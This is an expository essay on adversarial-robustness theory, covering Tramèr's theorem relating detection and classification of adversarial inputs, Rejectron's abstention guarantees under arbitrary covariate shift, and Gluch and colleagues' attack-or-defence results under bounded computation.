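A classifier that can't label every altered picture correctly could instead try to detect and refuse the altered ones, which only requires noticing that something is wrong. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, ignoring computation time, detection is easier than correct classification only by a factor of two in the size of the change. Readers can also use his theorem to spot doubtful claims about a new detector before anyone has attacked it.

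### Robust risk with and without rejection

Suppose an attacker can move each input by up to a distance ε. A classifier's robust risk at ε is the share of inputs for which it mislabels the input or at least one point the attacker could move it to. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

A system that can reject inputs succeeds on an input if it labels the unaltered version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other point within ε of it. Its robust risk with detection is the share of inputs on which it fails. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as a failure, just as mislabeling it does, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything. If the cat/dog system mislabels 3 of 100 unaltered photos and rejects another 5, and an attacker can get a wrong label accepted for 12 more, its robust risk with detection is 20%.

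### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β. This classifier never rejects anything. It labels an input in three steps:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point.
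3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Suppose each picture is a single number, with a cat photo at 0 and a dog photo at 3. The detector accepts anything within 0.2 of 0 as "cat" and anything within 0.2 of 3 as "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 2.7. An attacker can move the cat photo up to 2.7 at most and the dog photo down to 0.3 at most, but the "dog" region starts at 2.8 and the "cat" region ends at 0.2.

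The new classifier should therefore withstand changes of up to 1.35. If the attacker moves the cat to 1.35, the detector rejects it, and the search covers everything from 0 to 2.7. That range contains points accepted as "cat" but none accepted as "dog", so the classifier returns "cat". If the attacker moves the dog to 1.65, the search runs from 0.3 to 3 and finds only "dog". A search centred on 1.5 would find both labels, but the attacker can't move either picture that far.

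The general proof works backwards from an error. Suppose an attacker moves a picture x by at most ε/2 to a point x̂, and the classifier returns a wrong label. There are three ways this can happen:

- The detector accepted x̂ with the wrong label, so it fails on x at a distance of only ε/2.
- The search found a point x′ that the detector accepts with the wrong label. Since x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, x′ is at most ε from x.
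- The search found nothing, and the random label was wrong. The detector then rejects every point within ε/2 of x̂, including x itself, which is a false alarm.

In each case the detector has failed on x at distance ε, so the classifier can't fail on more pictures than the detector does. On unaltered pictures, the classifier is at least as accurate as the detector, because it copies every label the detector gives.

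Tramèr compares detecting and classifying adversarial inputs to detecting and correcting errors in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 000 for "cat" and 111 for "dog", the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem also has a converse, which says that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches for a point within ε/2 that gets a different label. If there is one, it rejects the input.

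On the line, a classifier that returns "cat" below 1.5 and "dog" from 1.5 upwards withstands changes of 1.35. The detector built from it rejects everything from 0.15 to 2.85, so it withstands changes of 2.7. To see why this works in general, suppose the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label at distance ε from x. The detector only accepts x̂ if the classifier gives every point within ε/2 of it the same label, so the point halfway to x must also have the wrong label. That point is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier isn't robust to changes of ε/2 at x.

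This construction lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The classifier labels a cat photo at 0.5 correctly, but the detector rejects it because the boundary is only 1.0 away. In general, the detector's accuracy on unaltered pictures equals the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers label 82% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly but have a robust accuracy of 27% to 64% at 8/255. A detector built from one of them for attacks at 16/255 would therefore answer at most 64% of unaltered pictures correctly.

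A certified classifier makes the search unnecessary because it can prove that its label stays the same within a certain distance. The detector can reject an input whenever the proof fails, although this may reject more inputs than the search would. Tramèr found that published certified results fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier he cites had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector by another team had 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

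### A test for published claims

Suppose a paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. By the theorem, someone could use it to build a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Most researchers would doubt a sudden jump from 79% to 90%, and he argues that they should doubt the detector just as much.

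Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers gave only error rates, so he added the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error to get an upper limit on robust risk. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of reached a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

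The table gives five of the 14. Three were described earlier: the extra class by Grosse and others, the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and others, and feature squeezing. The other two are by Miller and others and by Roth and others.

| Detector | Data | Largest change | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Digits | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
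| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 distance of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Miller and others | CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth and others | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, and none of the papers mentioned this. Weak testing probably explains these claims. Most of the papers had tried only fixed attacks, which Tramèr treated as an approximation of the worst case, and later attacks defeated many of the detectors. One paper claimed 74% on digits for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. Changes that large often let an attacker replace a 4 with a genuine 9, which a detector has no reason to reject.

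The 79% figure is hard to update because most results are for a budget of 8/255, not 4/255. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that most papers also use a single budget, typically 8/255. At that budget, the highest figure in *VanillaBench* is 64%, while CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of results, includes one of 71.1%. These figures can be used to check a detector tested at 16/255, but a detector tested at 8/255 has to be compared with the record at 4/255. That record may well have risen since 2022, so a claim of 80% would no longer be suspicious on these grounds alone.

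### Where the theorem stops

The classifier in the proof is not practical. For a 224 × 224 colour photo and a search distance of 4/255, each of the photo's 150,528 numbers can take up to nine values, so there are up to 9^150,528 points to search. The classifier only needs to find one point that the detector accepts, but no known method is guaranteed to do this in reasonable time when the detector is a deep network.

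The test is therefore convincing only if slow classifiers aren't much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr knows of no way to gain robustness from extra computing, and thinks the limit is a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures, but not on new ones. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did. Other researchers have proved that computing power is the obstacle for some artificial tasks, but Tramèr replies that human vision is efficient and copes with small changes to photographs. His argument seems a good reason to distrust a surprising claim about photographs, though it doesn't prove the claim false.

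The proof also requires a measure of change for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Patch size doesn't meet this requirement, because the combined change from a patch on the dog's ear and another on its tail may not fit inside any single patch of twice the size. The theorem therefore doesn't cover stickers and similar attacks. It doesn't cover the scanned invoice either, because robust risk counts only inputs that started out as part of the task.

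Within these limits, rejection still helps. A detector may be as robust at 8/255 as the best classifier is at 4/255, which is more robust than any classifier is at 8/255. But a detector that passes the test could still be weak. The claim by Roth and others was consistent with the robustness of the best classifiers, but that alone doesn't show that their detector works.

### Guarantees for any input at all

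Attackers don't always keep their changes small. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes spammers who get explicit images past filters by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. The paper proves a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, provided the learner may refuse to classify some of them and sees the whole unlabelled batch before deciding which to refuse.

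The learner needs to abstain on some inputs because the training data may contain nothing relevant to them. It needs to examine the whole batch because an attacker who finds a single input that the classifier gets wrong can submit that input thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, and the suspicious number of copies is visible only in the batch as a whole.

Suppose a dog's weight is healthy if it lies in an unknown range. The training records label 20 and 24 kg as healthy, and 15 and 30 kg as unhealthy. The lower limit must be somewhere between 15 and 20, and the upper limit between 24 and 30. A learner that declines to classify weights in these two gaps can classify all other weights correctly.

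For rules more complicated than a range, it is harder to see where the gaps are. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, finds them by comparing rules:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled data. In the example, it might choose the range from 18 to 27 kg.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees on many inputs in the test batch. If 40 of 100 test records show 17 kg, the range from 16 to 27 kg is such a rule.
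3. Refuse every input on which the two rules disagree, here the weights between 16 and 18 kg.
4. Repeat until no remaining rule disagrees with h on more than a small share of the batch.

This limits errors because the true rule is one of the candidates. If h were still wrong about many of the accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also limits unnecessary refusals, since it never refuses a training input and ordinary test inputs come from the same source.

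If the batch contained only one 17 kg dog, Rejectron might answer and get it wrong. The guarantee allows a small share of errors, so it doesn't protect every input.

### How much the learner may refuse

For n training examples and n test inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors in the batch and the share of refusals among ordinary inputs are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

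where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules of this kind can label in every possible way. For ranges, d is 2. A range can include either, both or neither of two weights, but it can't include the lightest and heaviest of three while leaving out the middle one.

With a δ of 0.01, ε* is 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

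Refusals in the test batch itself can't have a fixed limit, because the learner may be right to refuse the whole batch if every input is strange. The learner refuses at most a share of the batch equal to ε* plus the share of inputs that the attacker replaced. If the attacker replaces 500 of 10,000 weight records, the learner refuses at most 12.6% of the batch.

Complicated rules require much more data. With a VC dimension of one million, reaching an ε* of 10% would take nearly 7 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. Halving the errors and refusals may take four times as many labelled examples and four times as many test inputs.

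The main guarantee also assumes that the true rule belongs to the chosen class and stays the same after training. If the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, the lowest level of errors and refusals that anyone can guarantee is on the order of 10%. The guarantee further assumes that every input has a correct label, so it doesn't cover an invoice sent to a cat/dog classifier.

An experiment with handwritten letters tested a version of the algorithm that ignores labels. One test batch contained many copies of letters that the classifier had got wrong, and another mixed capitals with the lower-case letters used in training. The system had high accuracy on the letters it accepted, and most of those it refused were adversarial or capitals. A service that sorts photos overnight could use this method. A car can't wait for a batch, but an operator could run the algorithm each evening to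 find groups of suspicious inputs.

These results don't contradict the proof by Fang and colleagues that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general, because the detectors in that proof never see such inputs during training. In the example of the two towns, the learner would at least know which pictures had arrived.

Later work makes the algorithms more efficient. Rejectron depends on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data, and this search can be very slow. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replace the subroutine with a learner that only has to tolerate errors in one direction, and show that no weaker kind of learner is enough. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that remain efficient when inputs have many dimensions, for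 simple classes such as halfspaces, which divide inputs by a flat boundary. *Learning When to Stop* extends the approach to systems that imitate an expert and hand control back when conditions change. These efficient algorithms are still far from covering deep image classifiers.

### Either an attack or a defence

Tramèr's robust risk counts a bad input as a failure even if no attacker could find it. This can be too strict, since for some artificial tasks a classifier can withstand every attacker with realistic computing power, but no classifier can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, therefore limit the computing power of both attacker and defender, and let the attacker send any input.

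They measure a party's resources by the size of the circuit that would carry out its computation. One party gets size S, and its opponents get slightly less than √S. If the stronger party has a trillion logic gates, for example, its opponents have fewer than a million each. In a version of the paper from October 2026, they prove that every classification task that a learner of roughly the smaller size can learn has at least one of the following:

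- A transferable attack, which is a single procedure for producing inputs that every weaker defender often gets wrong. No weaker defender can flag these inputs at a rate noticeably different from its rate on ordinary ones.
- A defence, which publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging inputs. Against every weaker attacker, either the classifier answers mostly correctly or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones.

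It isn't obvious that one of these must exist, because every defender might have its own weakness, and each attack might work against some defenders and fail against others. The proof treats the contest as a game in which both sides may choose at random. Suppose one attack fools only defender 1 and another fools only defender 2. Neither attack transfers, but an attacker who tosses a coin to choose between them fools each defender half the time.

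A classic theorem of game theory implies that if no mixture of attacks does well against every defender, some mixture of defenders does well against every attack. A nearly optimal mixture needs only about √S strategies, each of size about √S, so its total size is about S, which is why the stronger party needs a quadratic advantage.

If the defenders win the game, the defence publishes an ordinary trained classifier and keeps the result of a coin toss secret. Depending on the toss, the defence flags either any input that the mixture of defenders flags or any input on which the mixture disagrees with the published classifier.

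The guarantees are weak in practice. For one choice of parameters, the attack makes every weaker defender wrong at least 10% of the time, and the defender flags attacks and ordinary inputs at rates less than one percentage point apart. If no such attack exists, the defence either has an error rate below 25% or flags attacks and ordinary inputs at rates at least 0.005 percentage points apart. The definition doesn't limit how many ordinary inputs the rule flags. If the rule flags about half of them, an operator would need roughly 400 million inputs to tell such a small difference from chance, and still wouldn't know which inputs came from the attacker.

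Detecting adversarial inputs is sometimes easier than classifying them and sometimes not. For a rule with a single threshold, such as "heavier than 20 kg", a defender can flag every weight that two thresholds that fit the training data would classify differently. This defence works against attackers of any size.

For the other outcome, Gluch and colleagues use public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each input contains one unencrypted bit and one encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. In ordinary inputs the two bits are the same, so a classifier can read the label from the unencrypted one. The attacker chooses both bits at random. No efficient defender can then tell the input from an ordinary one, or do much better than guess its label.

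Gluch and colleagues also show how to add such an encrypted bit to any other task, such as pet classification. But this changes the task, so it doesn't show that a transferable attack exists for ordinary pet photos. They cite a related result by Ball and others (2025), who show that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

### Tasks with many right answers

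The defence relies on comparing two answers to the same input. If a picture has exactly one correct label and two systems label it differently, at least one of them is wrong. But a letter can have many good summaries, so two different summaries aren't evidence of a mistake. The proof therefore doesn't extend to generative tasks, in which an input can have several valid answers.

Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues also construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the stronger party's advantage is slightly less than quadratic. Each question contains the current state of a long calculation that has no substantial shortcut. If the calculation has reached step ℓ, a valid answer must advance it by at least √ℓ steps, and that answer can serve as the next question.

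An attacker can therefore feed a published model's answers back to it until it fails, which takes about 2,000 rounds if the model's training covered a million steps. The attacker then sends the question that the model couldn't answer, encrypted so that the defender can't see how far the calculation has gone. A defender who may compute after the question arrives only has to continue the calculation, which at step one million means another 1,000 steps, and can do so without decrypting the question. Every model fixed in advance loses to some attacker, but no single attack defeats a defender that works on each question as it arrives.

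Computing after the input arrives can't create the same separation in classification, because a defender could build the extra computation into its flagging rule and flag any input on which the result disagrees with the published label. It is still unknown whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence when the stronger party's advantage is less than quadratic.
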